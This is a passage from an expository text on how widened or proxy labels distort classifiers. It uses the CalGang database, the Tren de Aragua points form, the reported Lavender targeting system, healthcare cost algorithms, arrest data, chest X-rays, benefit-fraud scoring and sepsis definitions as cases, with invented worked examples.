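Flagging the same people as before may not be the right aim, since the hospital widened the definition to include others. But a threshold on the new total treats an attack and a threat as equally important. Suppose the hospital decides that sending a nurse to a patient who would attack someone is worth 10 points, that sending one to a patient who would only make threats is worth 1, and that sending one to anybody else loses 1. The expected value for a patient with an earlier assault is 0.30 × 10 + 0.10 × 1 − 0.60 × 1 = 2.5 points. For a confused patient it is 0.05 × 10 + 0.60 × 1 − 0.35 × 1 = 0.75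 points. The nurse should therefore go to the patient with the earlier assault, even though that patient's retrained score is lower (0.40 against 0.65). To work this out, the hospital needs separate probabilities for attacks and for threats alone, but the retrained classifier gives only their sum.

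## Labels based on weak affiliation

A hospital that wants separate probabilities for attacks and for threats can get the labels, because its staff see which of the two happened. Armies and police forces seldom see anyone join an armed group or a gang, so they label people by their ties to the group, such as a job, a brother or a phone call, and have to decide which ties are enough for a positive label. A *weak-affiliation label* is a positive label that someone gets for a loose tie to a group rather than for membership or conduct.

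### Grades of affiliation

Ties to an armed group run roughly from strong to weak:

| Tie | Example | What the tie leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Fires rockets for the group | Whether the person will do it again |
| Formal membership | Has joined a unit and takes orders | Whether the person has ever fought |
| Paid non-combat work | Drives an ambulance for a ministry that the group runs | Whether the person supports the group |
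| Past membership | Left the group six years ago | Whether the person would go back |
| Kinship | Is a fighter's sister | Whether she knows what the fighter does |
| Contact | Is in a group chat with a fighter | Whether the person knows that the other is a fighter |

The order isn't strict. An army may worry more about a paid accountant who buys the group's weapons than about a recruit who never turns up.

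An authority may count a weak tie as membership, as the imaginary army did with road tolls, or treat it only as evidence of a stronger tie. Suppose someone who regularly calls fighters turns out to be their dentist. The dentist should come off the list of members if the calls were only evidence of a stronger tie, but stays on if the calls themselves count as membership.

### California's gang database

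Police forces in California share a database of suspected gang members called CalGang. An agency could add anyone who met at least two criteria. According to Police1, a news site for police officers, these included admitting membership, having gang tattoos, being affiliated with known gang members and frequenting gang areas. WitnessLA, a criminal justice news site, also lists clothing that might be gang-related, and reports more than 150,000 people in the database. A teenager who lives on a gang's street and walks to school with a cousin in the gang could meet two criteria without doing anything for the gang.

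In 2016 California's state auditor examined the CalGang entries for 100 people and found that 13 lacked the required criteria. Police1 also reports that 42 people in the database were supposedly less than a year old when police added them, and that more than 600 had removal dates beyond the five-year limit. The California State Auditor (2016) added that the two bodies running CalGang acted without statutory authority or transparency.

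The 13 unsupported entries don't meet the definition of their label. The other 87 do, but this doesn't show that all 87 people are gang members. An audit that compares entries with the criteria can't flag the entry for the teenager with the cousin, because it meets them.

California's justice department later asked agencies to check whether "reasonable suspicion" of criminal gang activity supported each entry, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2015-130 Recommendation 12 Responses*. This stricter test concerns conduct, and a person's clothes and company are weak evidence of conduct. The auditor rated the follow-up "partially implemented".

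### Points for membership of Tren de Aragua

In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, against Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The proclamation made its members liable to removal if they were Venezuelan citizens aged 14 or over and neither citizens nor permanent residents of the United States. To decide who was a member, officers filled in a form attached to the Department of Justice's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025). These are some of its items:

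| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Conviction under a law against the gang's activities | 10 |
| Telling an officer, even unwittingly, that one is a member or associate | 10 |
| Phone calls with known members about the gang's business | 10 |
| Taking part in crime with members | 6 |
| Messages that discuss business with known members "and/or are communicating with" them | 6 |
| A police or intelligence report that identifies the person as a member | 4 |
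| Tattoos denoting membership or loyalty | 4 |
| Insignia or dress known to indicate allegiance | 4 |
| Doing business with the gang, for example as a service provider | 2 |
| Living with known members | 2 |
| Appearing in group photos with two or more known members | 2 |

A person with 8 points or more counts as a member. The officer must consult a supervisor and the agency's lawyers before deciding if the total is 6 or 7, or if every point comes from symbols or association, even when the total is 8 or more. At least one scoring category must involve conduct or information from the past five years. A supervisor reviews every decision and may consider any relevant fact.

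The points don't match the degree of affiliation. A Venezuelan man who shares a flat with his brother, a known member, and texts him about groceries would get 2 points for living with him and 6 for the messages, for a total of 8. The rule about symbols and association doesn't apply, because messages belong to a separate category, "Documents and Communications". An officer could read the item on messages more narrowly, as covering only those about gang business, but its wording doesn't require this. Someone whose only item is committing a crime with members would get 6, which leaves the decision open.

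The form also allows one fact to count twice. A tattoo gives 4 points, and a police report that names the person as a member gives another 4, even if the police wrote the report because of the tattoo. If officers treat everyone who reaches 8 points as a "known member", the man's flatmates and friends can also get points because of their link to the man with the groceries.

The department's memo defines an alien enemy as, among other things, a member of the gang "as determined by reference to" the form. Eight points are then both the evidence of membership and the definition of it, even though the form by itself appears only to collect evidence, and an officer who learned what the texts were about could discount them. The form doesn't link any total to a probability that the person actually belongs to the gang. According to a footnote, a total of 5 points or fewer "is not a finding" that someone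 is not an alien enemy, and officers may revisit the decision.

The tattoo item depends on which tattoos an officer thinks indicate gang membership, and agencies disagreed about this. Michigan Public (2025) reports that federal investigators and local forces such as the Texas Department of Public Safety had associated the gang with images including trains, stars, crowns and clocks. *Declaration of Oscar Sarabia Roman* (Sarabia Roman, 2025) reproduces an earlier notice from the Border Patrol's El Paso office, which a lawyer for the deportees filed. The notice listed trains and stars on the shoulders as possible signs of membership, but described clocks, roses and Chicago Bulls clothing as typical of Venezuelan culture and not a definite sign.

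### How officials defended the labels

In March 2025, the United States flew 238 Venezuelans it accused of gang membership to a prison in El Salvador. Robert Cerna, an official at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), defended the vetting under oath two days after the proclamation. He wrote in *Declaration of Robert L. Cerna* (2025) that experienced officers had "carefully vetted" each person using court records, surveillance, interviews, victims' statements and other sources, and that ICE "did not simply rely on" social media posts, hand gestures or tattoos alone. He also described some serious cases, including a man wanted in Chile for kidnapping for ransom and a criminal conspiracy involving the gang.

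Cerna accepted that many of the men had no criminal record in the United States, and explained that they had been there only a short time. He also argued in the declaration that, given their association with the gang, the lack of specific information about each man "actually highlights the risk they pose". This argument has some force when judging how dangerous known members are, since a member's clean record may show only that nobody has caught him. It can't help to show that someone is a member, because it assumes he is. An official who used it that way could count either a conviction or the absence of one as evidence of membership.

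WLRN's *The men Trump deported to a Salvadoran prison* (2025) reports that, according to the government's own data, at least 197 of the men had no convictions in the United States and only six had convictions for violent offences. At least 166 had tattoos, and interviews and court records indicated that the government had relied heavily on the tattoos. The Texas Tribune (2025) and its partners compared the 238 names with lists of about 1,400 alleged gang members kept by Venezuelan officials and Interpol, and found no matches.

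None of this proves that a particular man was not a member, since a member may have no convictions. The Texas Tribune warned that crimes might be missing from its data. The lists are also incomplete if Cerna's account of the man wanted in Chile is right. But if the labels were mostly correct, one would expect at least a few matches, unless the lists covered only a small part of the gang.

A hearing is one of the few ways to check such a label against the facts about a person. The March guidance ruled out any hearing or judicial review. An amended version in April let people challenge their removal in court by a writ of habeas corpus, but kept the same points and thresholds. The courts may not settle for some time whether the president can use the Alien Enemies Act this way. ABC News' *Appeals court dismisses case challenging Alien Enemies Act* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit appeals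 court ended one challenge in August 2026 without ruling on that question. Law360's *Full 5th Circ. Moots Challenge Of Trump's Use Of Enemies Act* explains that the government had meanwhile deported the three plaintiffs without invoking the Act.

### Lavender

People chose the points on the American form. When a classifier learns its own weights instead, a weak-affiliation label can do damage that is harder to see, because it affects the scores of people who have no tie to the group. The best-known alleged example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used to identify targets in Gaza after the attack of 7 October 2023, in which militants led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240. The main account, Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (+972 Magazine, 2024), relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war.

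According to these officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known operatives of Hamas and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and looked for those characteristics in the rest of the population. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. The book's examples of incriminating features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

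The officers describe a category that widened in several places:

- *The people the army would bomb at home.* In earlier wars a "human target" was a senior commander. After 7 October the army extended the term to every operative of Hamas's military wing, whatever their rank. A list of a few dozen people grew to tens of thousands, too many for officers to investigate one by one, and the army turned to Lavender.
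- *The labels in the training data.* Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that it used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, which Hamas ran, and civil defence workers. The source didn't regard the ministry's employees as militants.
- *The definition in daily use.* A senior officer, "B.", said that there were times when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and that the machine then began to produce police officers and civil defence personnel. B. thought it a shame to waste bombs on them, because they helped the Hamas government but didn't really endanger soldiers.

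Extending "human target" from commanders to all ranks lowers the rank required within the military wing. Adding civil defence workers changes the criterion from membership of that wing to paid non-combat work for a government. B. also said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that the total, which peaked at 37,000, depended on where it "set the bar" for being an operative. B.'s account conflates two changes, since lowering a threshold doesn't redefine what an operative is.

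Some of the reported mistakes were cases of mistaken identity, unrelated to how an operative was defined. Lavender sometimes flagged people who shared a name with an operative or used a phone that had once belonged to one. B. thought most errors arose when a target gave his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. Officers could have discovered that they had the wrong man by investigating more carefully. But if a civil defence worker was labelled an operative in the training data, they could have confirmed his name, phone and job and still found nothing wrong with the label.

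The reported safeguard was too weak to catch either kind of error. Before approving the bombing of a suspected junior militant, B. spent about 20 seconds checking that the target was a man, on the assumption that the armed groups had no female members.

### What "90 percent" measured

About two weeks into the war, the army authorized officers to adopt Lavender's lists without checking each name. The officers told +972 Magazine that this followed a manual check of several hundred randomly chosen targets, in which Lavender was 90% accurate.

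The report says in one passage that Lavender was 90% accurate in identifying a person's "affiliation with Hamas", and in another that the remaining 10% "were not members of the Hamas military wing at all". The second description matches Lavender's stated purpose, which was to mark operatives in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The first covers many more people, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and clerks.

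The difference could be large. Suppose the checkers looked at 300 people and found that 270 had some affiliation with Hamas, but only 200 belonged to its military wing. Lavender's precision would be 90% for affiliation and 67% for the military wing. Everyone in the military wing is also affiliated with Hamas, so if the check tested affiliation and found 90%, precision for the military wing could be at most 90%. In a random sample of 300, chance would typically move a figure of 90% by no more than about three percentage points either way, much less than the gap in this example.

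The checkers also needed a way to decide who counted as affiliated. One officer called the boundary vague and asked whether it included an unpaid helper or a former Hamas member. Two careful checkers could answer differently and so report different accuracies for the same list.

Even a correct figure would apply only to the threshold and definition in force at the time. If the army later lowered the threshold, it added people with lower ratings, among whom mistakes were probably more common. If it broadened the definition, a new check against the broader one could have given a higher figure even if the list contained fewer fighters.

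### The denial and the technical evidence

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian, denying that it used AI to identify militants or to predict "whether a person is a terrorist". It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the definitions in international law, which it gave as membership of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or direct participation in hostilities. It added that this legal policy didn't change during the war.

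That last claim is compatible with part of the officers' account. The law the IDF cites doesn't distinguish between ranks, so the army could have begun to bomb junior fighters at home without changing its view of who was a lawful target. The IDF's claim that analysts examined each target independently describes what its directives require. As a description of what officers did, it is inconsistent with their account of a 20-second check of the target's sex.

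Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, had no access to Lavender, so it looked for technical evidence elsewhere. It drew on the Unit 8200 commander's book and on a February 2023 presentation in which the unit's head of data science and AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The tool rated people by their suspected association with a militant group, and the officer said it was first used in Gaza in 2021. This account is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist, unless the military had stopped using the tool or means something narrower by those words. The officer, whose talk +972 Magazine also obtained, stressed that people make the final decisions.

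But the presentation doesn't prove that Lavender works this way. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or another system built on the same technology. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said Lavender was developed for the war that began in 2023, which would suggest that the tool was a different system or an earlier version of Lavender. Human Rights Watch also could not document when or where the army used the tool. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, observes that the IDF doesn't seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

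### Learning from a list of known members

According to Human Rights Watch, the tool in the presentation used *positive-unlabelled learning*. Ordinary supervised learning needs examples of both members and non-members, but an army may have only a list of people it believes to be members and a large population it knows little about. Most of that population are non-members, but some are members it hasn't found. The American points form puts its users in a similar position, since someone with a high total is counted as a member, but a low total doesn't prove that they aren't one.

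The computer scientists Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed in 2008 when such data are good enough. Let y = 1 mean that a person is a member and s = 1 that the person is on the list. Suppose that:

1. Everyone on the list is a member.
2. Every member had the same chance, c, of getting onto the list, whatever their features.

A person with features x is then on the list only if they are a member and the army happened to find them, so:

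P(s = 1∣x) = c × P(y = 1∣x)

The army can train an ordinary classifier to tell listed people from everyone else. Its scores will be too low, but they will rank people correctly because c is the same for all of them. If the list contains a quarter of all members, a score of 0.10 means a 0.40 chance of membership. The mathematics is sound when both assumptions hold, so Human Rights Watch is too harsh in saying that the method relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". But the criticism may be fair when the method is used where the assumptions don't hold.

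The second assumption looks doubtful for Gaza. B. said that Israel hadn't routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. If the list consisted mainly of commanders, a classifier would have learned what distinguishes commanders from other people. It would then give low scores to junior fighters who lived differently from commanders, and high scores to civilians whose phone records resembled a commander's.

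*Contamination* puts people on the list who aren't members, which breaks the first assumption. In an invented example, 5% of fighters (the core cases), 60% of civil defence workers (the added cases) and 6% of the whole population make a burst of short phone calls just after each air strike. Rescue workers make these calls to find out where to go.

A *likelihood ratio* shows how much the pattern should raise or lower suspicion. Here it is the share of listed people who have the pattern divided by the share of the population who have it. If the list contains only fighters, the ratio is:

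0.05 / 0.06 = 0.83

This is below 1, so the pattern counts slightly against being a fighter. If a fifth of the people on the list are civil defence workers, the ratio becomes:

(0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60) / 0.06 = 0.16 / 0.06 = 2.67

When civil defence workers make up a fifth of the list, the same calls make a person look more than two and a half times as suspicious as average, although nothing about fighters has changed. The ratio reaches 1 when 0.05 + 0.55a = 0.06, where a is the share of the list made up of civil defence workers, which gives a share of about 1.8%. Two wrong labels in every hundred are therefore enough to make the pattern count against someone instead of in their favour.

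Even if the army really does count civil defence workers as members, that doesn't fully justify the classifier's response, because many other people share the pattern. Take the earlier population of a million, with 10,000 core cases and 30,000 added ones, and suppose the added cases are all civil defence workers. Of the 60,000 people who make these calls, 500 are fighters, 18,000 are civil defence workers, and 41,500 are neither. Those 41,500 might be doctors, reporters or people with large families.

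The source who had worked with Lavender's training team made the same objection to +972 Magazine. The source argued that even someone who considered the ministry's employees legitimate targets should worry, because training on people with a "civilian communication profile" makes the system more likely to select other civilians. The size of this effect can't be estimated from the invented figures, because a real classifier combines many features, some of which might separate rescue workers from doctors, and nobody outside the military knows what share of the training list was contaminated.

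Israeli authorities have used broad definitions of terrorism in the West Bank, where the military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as "terrorist groups" and detained people for membership of banned organisations. Human Rights Watch raises the risk that similar definitions could be used to label data for a tool like Lavender, whose output would then reflect them, but doesn't claim to know that this happened.

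### Terrorism watch-lists in 2025 and 2026

In the United States, the word "terrorist" has recently come to cover more groups. The Department of Justice's memo of March 2025 notes that the government had designated Tren de Aragua a foreign terrorist organisation. Cerna's declaration describes the deported men as people who "were designated as foreign terrorists", although the designation in the memo applies to the gang. On this reasoning, someone who reaches 8 points is labelled a member and therefore a terrorist. An official who sees only the label "terrorist" can't tell whether the person planned an attack or texted a brother.

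The FBI office that manages the government's main terrorism watch-list was founded in 2003 as the Terrorist Screening Center. The second Trump administration has renamed it the Threat Screening Center, according to a July 2026 article in Reason. Most of the hundreds of thousands of people on the list are foreigners with suspected ties to jihadist organisations. Fewer than 10,000 were Americans when the administration took office. In September 2025 the White House published NSPM-7, a memorandum on domestic terrorism and organised political violence that directs security agencies' attention to themes such as "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity". Holding such opinions ties a person to an organisation even more loosely than a phone call does. But the memorandum sets priorities, and the passages Reason quotes don't state a rule for adding names to the list.

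In March 2026 the FBI asked technology companies for information about AI that could help the center. The system should compare new data with existing records for "similarity, pattern alignment, and attribute correlation". Reason interprets this as a plan to predict who might be a terrorist. The request's wording is narrower. The system has to predict "where additional relevant information may be derived" across the government's databases, which could mean finding more records about someone already on the list. The request mentions NSPM-7, but Reason thinks this probably refers to a 2017 directive with the same number, which expanded the sharing of watch-list information. The FBI declined to comment. Its request for information doesn't commit it to buying anything.

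If the center did use similarity to existing records to suggest new names, those records would serve as the labelled positives in positive-unlabelled learning. Adding people for their opinions would then change the scores of others who had never expressed those opinions but whose travel or contacts resembled those of the people added.

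## Proxy features under a wider definition

If a classifier used people's travel to suggest new names for a terrorism watch-list, travel would be a *proxy feature*, an input that predicts the label because it is associated with the construct but isn't part of it. People who plan attacks may travel to a particular city more often than others, but the trip itself isn't terrorism. A *proxy label* is a recorded outcome that stands in for the construct, such as arrest in place of offending. Writers call both "proxies", but a classifier takes in proxy features and learns to predict a proxy label, and either can fail while the other works well.

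### Health costs in place of health needs

American health systems use software to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that provide extra attention from nurses and doctors. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used example at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs in the next year, and the hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme.

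Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. The score was well calibrated as a prediction of cost for both groups. At the median score, for example, Black patients' care later cost $5,147 and white patients' care $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year, perhaps because of poverty, distrust or doctors' bias. An accurate prediction of their costs therefore underestimated their needs.

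To find out how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same kinds of features and changed only the label:

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
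| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The features were adequate, since they identified sicker patients once the label measured illness. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health. The new label reduced the excess of chronic illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same scores, by 84%.

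The experiment also shows that a change of label can have a large effect even when it looks unimportant. The share of Black patients in the top group almost doubled from the first label to the third, even though the three models' predictions were highly correlated and each model predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well.

### Arrest in place of offending

Liu and colleagues distinguish constructs that are expensive to measure, such as health needs, from those that nobody can observe directly, such as true criminal behaviour. Courts' risk tools mostly learn from arrests, a proxy for criminal behaviour. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this proxy on violent crime, where many researchers thought it was most reliable. They analysed almost 3.5 million single-victim, single-offender incidents that police in 16 American states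 recorded between 2007 and 2016.

In Nashville, 54% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 26% in Memphis. A tool trained on arrests from both cities would tend to underestimate how often people in Memphis reoffend. Police in each city arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But across the 16 states, 56% of white offenders' crimes led to an arrest, compared with 42% of Black offenders' crimes, largely because arrests were rarer in places with a larger share of Black offenders. For drug and traffic offences, by contrast, ample evidence shows that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, so no single correction would fix the label for every crime.

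These figures leave out crimes that nobody reported. Some police agencies may also have failed to submit incidents that didn't lead to an arrest, which would exaggerate the differences between places. *Man and machine* (2026) finds that studies of risk tools still often use re-arrest or reconviction as the outcome and notes that the gap between recorded and real crime can vary with police resources.

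Records can also mislead when someone acted to prevent the outcome. If a nurse's constant presence stops a patient from attacking anyone, the records make that patient look safe. One remedy is to train only on patients who had no such nurse, provided that the features capture whatever made staff assign one. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, prompted 11 language models to write code for similar problems. Without guidance, none of the six earlier models' responses on child welfare or healthcare handled the problem. The five newer models handled it in 23% of their child-welfare responses and 2% of their healthcare responses. Another 57% of their child-welfare responses mentioned the problem in the explanation but didn't fix it in the code. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99–100% of responses were right.

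### When a good feature makes a proxy label worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that adding features can make a model worse when its label is a proxy. Modellers often add every available feature because they assume extra information can't hurt.

Two people may have the same arrest record when only one of them lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences, because an offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person is less likely than the other to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of offending.

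Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy label, X the existing features and Z the extra one. Suppose that, among people with the same X, Z tends to rise with Y′ but fall with Y, or the reverse. If the best prediction of Y′ is also linear in Z, then leaving Z out gives predictions of Y that are at least as good as those made with it, measured by average squared error. A modeller can check from data how Z relates to Y′, but usually has to assume how it relates to Y.

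### Chest drains in X-rays

A feature can also fail when the label is largely right. A *pneumothorax* is a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the chest. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain, then recorded which positive test images showed a drain.

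The model's overall AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. About 80% of the cases had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected performance on them. Patients without a drain are in more danger, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while a treated one is usually harmless. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) later found that models predicted pneumothorax with higher confidence when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

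Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term *hidden stratification* for unrecognised subgroups within a label that affect a model's performance. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem in newer AI models that work with both images and text, where average accuracy hides failures on particular diagnoses.

Widening a definition can have a similar effect, although nobody had widened the definition of pneumothorax. Suppose a hospital wants to find untreated cases (the core cases), but its label also covers treated ones (the added cases). The added cases outnumber the core cases four to one, and most of them share a conspicuous sign that the core cases lack. A classifier can do well on the label by learning that sign.

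### How widening changes which features count

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used an algorithm to look for benefit fraud. According to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026), the department used inaccurate claims as a proxy for fraudulent ones, so the label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud. Investigations later found that the algorithm made systematically more errors for some groups, including groups defined by age and disability, though this doesn't prove that the broad label was the cause.

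An invented example shows how such a label can redirect suspicion. A benefits agency has 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are deliberately fraudulent, 4,000 contain honest mistakes and 95,000 are correct. Its classifier uses two features. One is whether the payment goes to a bank account that appears on other claims, which is true of 40% of fraudulent claims and 2% of all others. The other is whether the claimant works irregular hours, which makes income hard to report. This is true of 60% of claims with honest mistakes and 10% of all others. The two features are independent within each of the three groups.

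The agency first defines "fraudulent" as deliberately false, then widens it to cover any incorrect claim. Here the likelihood ratio compares claims inside the category with claims outside it, not with the whole population:

| Feature | Likelihood ratio, old definition | Likelihood ratio, wider definition |
|---|---|---|
| Shared bank account | 0.40 / 0.02 = 20 | 0.096 / 0.02 = 4.8 |
| Irregular hours | 0.10 / 0.12 = 0.83 | 0.50 / 0.10 = 5.0 |

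The figures of 0.096 and 0.50 are weighted averages. Core cases make up a fifth of the wider category, so the proportion with a shared account is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.096. Irregular hours used to count slightly in a claimant's favour. They now count against a claimant slightly more than a shared account does, although the people who commit fraud have not changed.

If the agency keeps its old classifier, the shared account still helps to find deliberate fraud but is useless for finding mistakes, because it is no more common among mistaken claims than among correct ones. If the agency retrains, the probabilities become:

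| Features | Deliberate fraud | Honest mistakes | Correct claims | Old probability of "fraudulent" | New probability of "fraudulent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared account only | 360 | 32 | 1,710 | 17.1% | 18.6% |
| Irregular hours only | 60 | 2,352 | 9,310 | 0.5% | 20.6% |
| Both | 40 | 48 | 190 | 14.4% | 31.7% |
| Neither | 540 | 1,568 | 83,790 | 0.6% | 2.5% |

At a threshold of 10%, the old classifier flags the 2,380 claims with a shared account. The retrained one also flags 11,722 claims whose only warning sign is irregular hours. Of these, 9,310 are correct and 60 are deliberate fraud. The retrained classifier flags a waiter's correct claim as "fraud" because other people with irregular hours make mistakes on theirs.

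The agency might respond to the extra work by raising the threshold to 20%. It would then stop flagging claims with only a shared account, which include 360 of the 1,000 deliberate frauds, but it would still flag the waiter.

### When the definition lists the inputs

Authorities often widen a definition by adding signs that are easy to record. If the classifier uses those signs as features, its accuracy can rise without any improvement in what it finds.

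Suppose the agency instead widens its original definition so that "fraudulent" covers deliberate fraud and any claim with a shared bank account. The category grows from 1,000 claims to 2,980. The agency still flags the same 2,380 claims with a shared account. All of them are now "fraudulent" by definition, so precision rises from 17% to 100% and recall from 40% to 80%. The flags still catch only 400 deliberate frauds, so the new accuracy figures largely measure how well the shared-account feature predicts itself.

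Similarly, if an agency trained a classifier on labels from the American points form for gang membership and gave it tattoos and messages as features, the classifier could reach high accuracy on those labels by relearning the form's scoring rules, even if the form identified the wrong people. The label and the features can also overlap only partly, as when a sepsis label depends in part on an order for antibiotics and drug orders are among the classifier's features.

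To avoid this circularity, someone has to compare the scores with independent evidence. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before use, sets three conditions for a measure of patients' needs used to check a classifier. The measure must not depend on the training label or the features used to construct that label. A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than of how much care people use. It must come from outside the classifier's data pipeline. The benefits agency could meet similar conditions by having investigators examine a random sample of claims without seeing the bank details.

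### Does a proxy need to do more than predict?

A defender of proxies could reply that a barometer can forecast rain without being part of the weather. The maker of the healthcare algorithm had some reason to predict cost, since costs and needs are highly correlated and one aim of the programmes was to save money. The Society of Actuaries also judged accuracy by how well algorithms predicted cost when it evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind.

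The defence works as long as the proxy keeps the same relation to the construct. A barometer predicts rain reliably because air pressure and rain are related in the same way this year as last. The chest drain shows how a proxy can fail without any change of definition. It predicts pneumothorax well in an archive full of treated patients, but it can't help detect the condition in someone who has just arrived at the emergency department and has no drain yet.

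A model that predicts one outcome well can still predict another better. Coston trained a model to predict whether law students would get above-median grades in their first year, using only their admission test scores and undergraduate grades. Its AUC was 0.63 for first-year grades, 0.76 for passing the bar exam and 0.89 for whether the student was white. Coston's statistical test could not establish that the model predicted academic outcomes better than it predicted race. The AUC figures are more convincing evidence, because the test compares the size of prediction errors, and almost any score predicts race with small errors when 93% of the students are white. In the same study, the scores of COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, had an AUC of 0.70 for re-arrest and 0.69 for being under 25. Using the same test, Coston could not establish that the scores predicted re-arrest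 better than they predicted being under 25.

A proxy may not remain stable after a redefinition, because past experience with it came from core cases. If the added cases have the feature about as often as the core cases do, the defence of the proxy still holds. For example, the benefits agency might widen "fraudulent" to include a new kind of deliberate deception and find that shared accounts are just as common in those cases. But it can't learn this from how the feature performed under the old definition.

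Even after retraining, a proxy's usefulness depends on the mixture of cases in the category. Suppose the agency makes its form easier to fill in, and half of the honest mistakes become correct claims. If the shared account remains as common as before among fraudulent claims, and as common as before among all other claims, its likelihood ratio under the wider definition rises from 4.8 to 7.3. The classifier's weights would then be out of date, even though the people who commit fraud were behaving as before.

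## What happened when medical definitions changed

Medical panels have changed the definitions of several diseases after researchers had built models to predict them, so there are real figures to compare with the invented ones for fraud and armed groups. Researchers can label the same hospital records under two definitions and compare the results. Most such studies measure performance, or how closely a model's scores match a label. Few give evidence about meaning, such as whether the patients a definition adds or removes are as ill as the rest.

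### Building a sepsis label from hospital records

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. No test confirms it, so researchers write a rule and run it over patients' records. The usual rule in research, called Sepsis-3, dates from 2016 and has two parts:

- *Suspected infection.* Records seldom state what a doctor suspected, so the rule infers it from what the doctor did. The doctor must have ordered a blood culture, which tests for microbes in the blood, and given antibiotics at about the same time.
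- *Organ dysfunction.* The patient's SOFA score must rise by at least two points. SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) adds up points for trouble in the lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, nervous system and blood clotting.

Someone still has to decide what "about the same time" means for the antibiotics and the culture. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (2024), Cohen, Foster and colleagues required the culture within 24 hours if the antibiotics came first, and the antibiotics within 72 hours if the culture came first. They ignored single precautionary doses of antibiotics.

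The label therefore depends on doctors' behaviour as well as patients' bodies. A septic patient gets a "no" if the doctor never suspects an infection, and a patient whose kidneys are failing for some other reason can get a "yes" if a cautious doctor orders a culture and starts antibiotics. Ganatra, Shamim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* that the criteria for sepsis changed during the years the database covers, so the same child's record can count as septic or not depending on which criteria a researcher picks.

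### Three readings of when sepsis begins

A model that warns of sepsis in advance also needs an onset time, which Sepsis-3 doesn't specify. Cohen and colleagues found three interpretations of onset in the research literature: when organ function worsens, when a doctor first suspects infection, or whichever of these comes first.

They compared the readings on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, using three types of model: a set of decision trees, a neural network, and a survival model, which estimates how the risk of an event changes over time. They trained each model separately on each reading to predict sepsis six hours ahead. Depending on the definition, the records contained between 867 and 2,178 admissions with sepsis. These were the AUCs:

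| Sepsis begins when | Decision trees | Neural network | Survival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ function worsens | 0.832 | 0.805 | 0.799 |
| A doctor suspects infection | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Either happens | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.780 |

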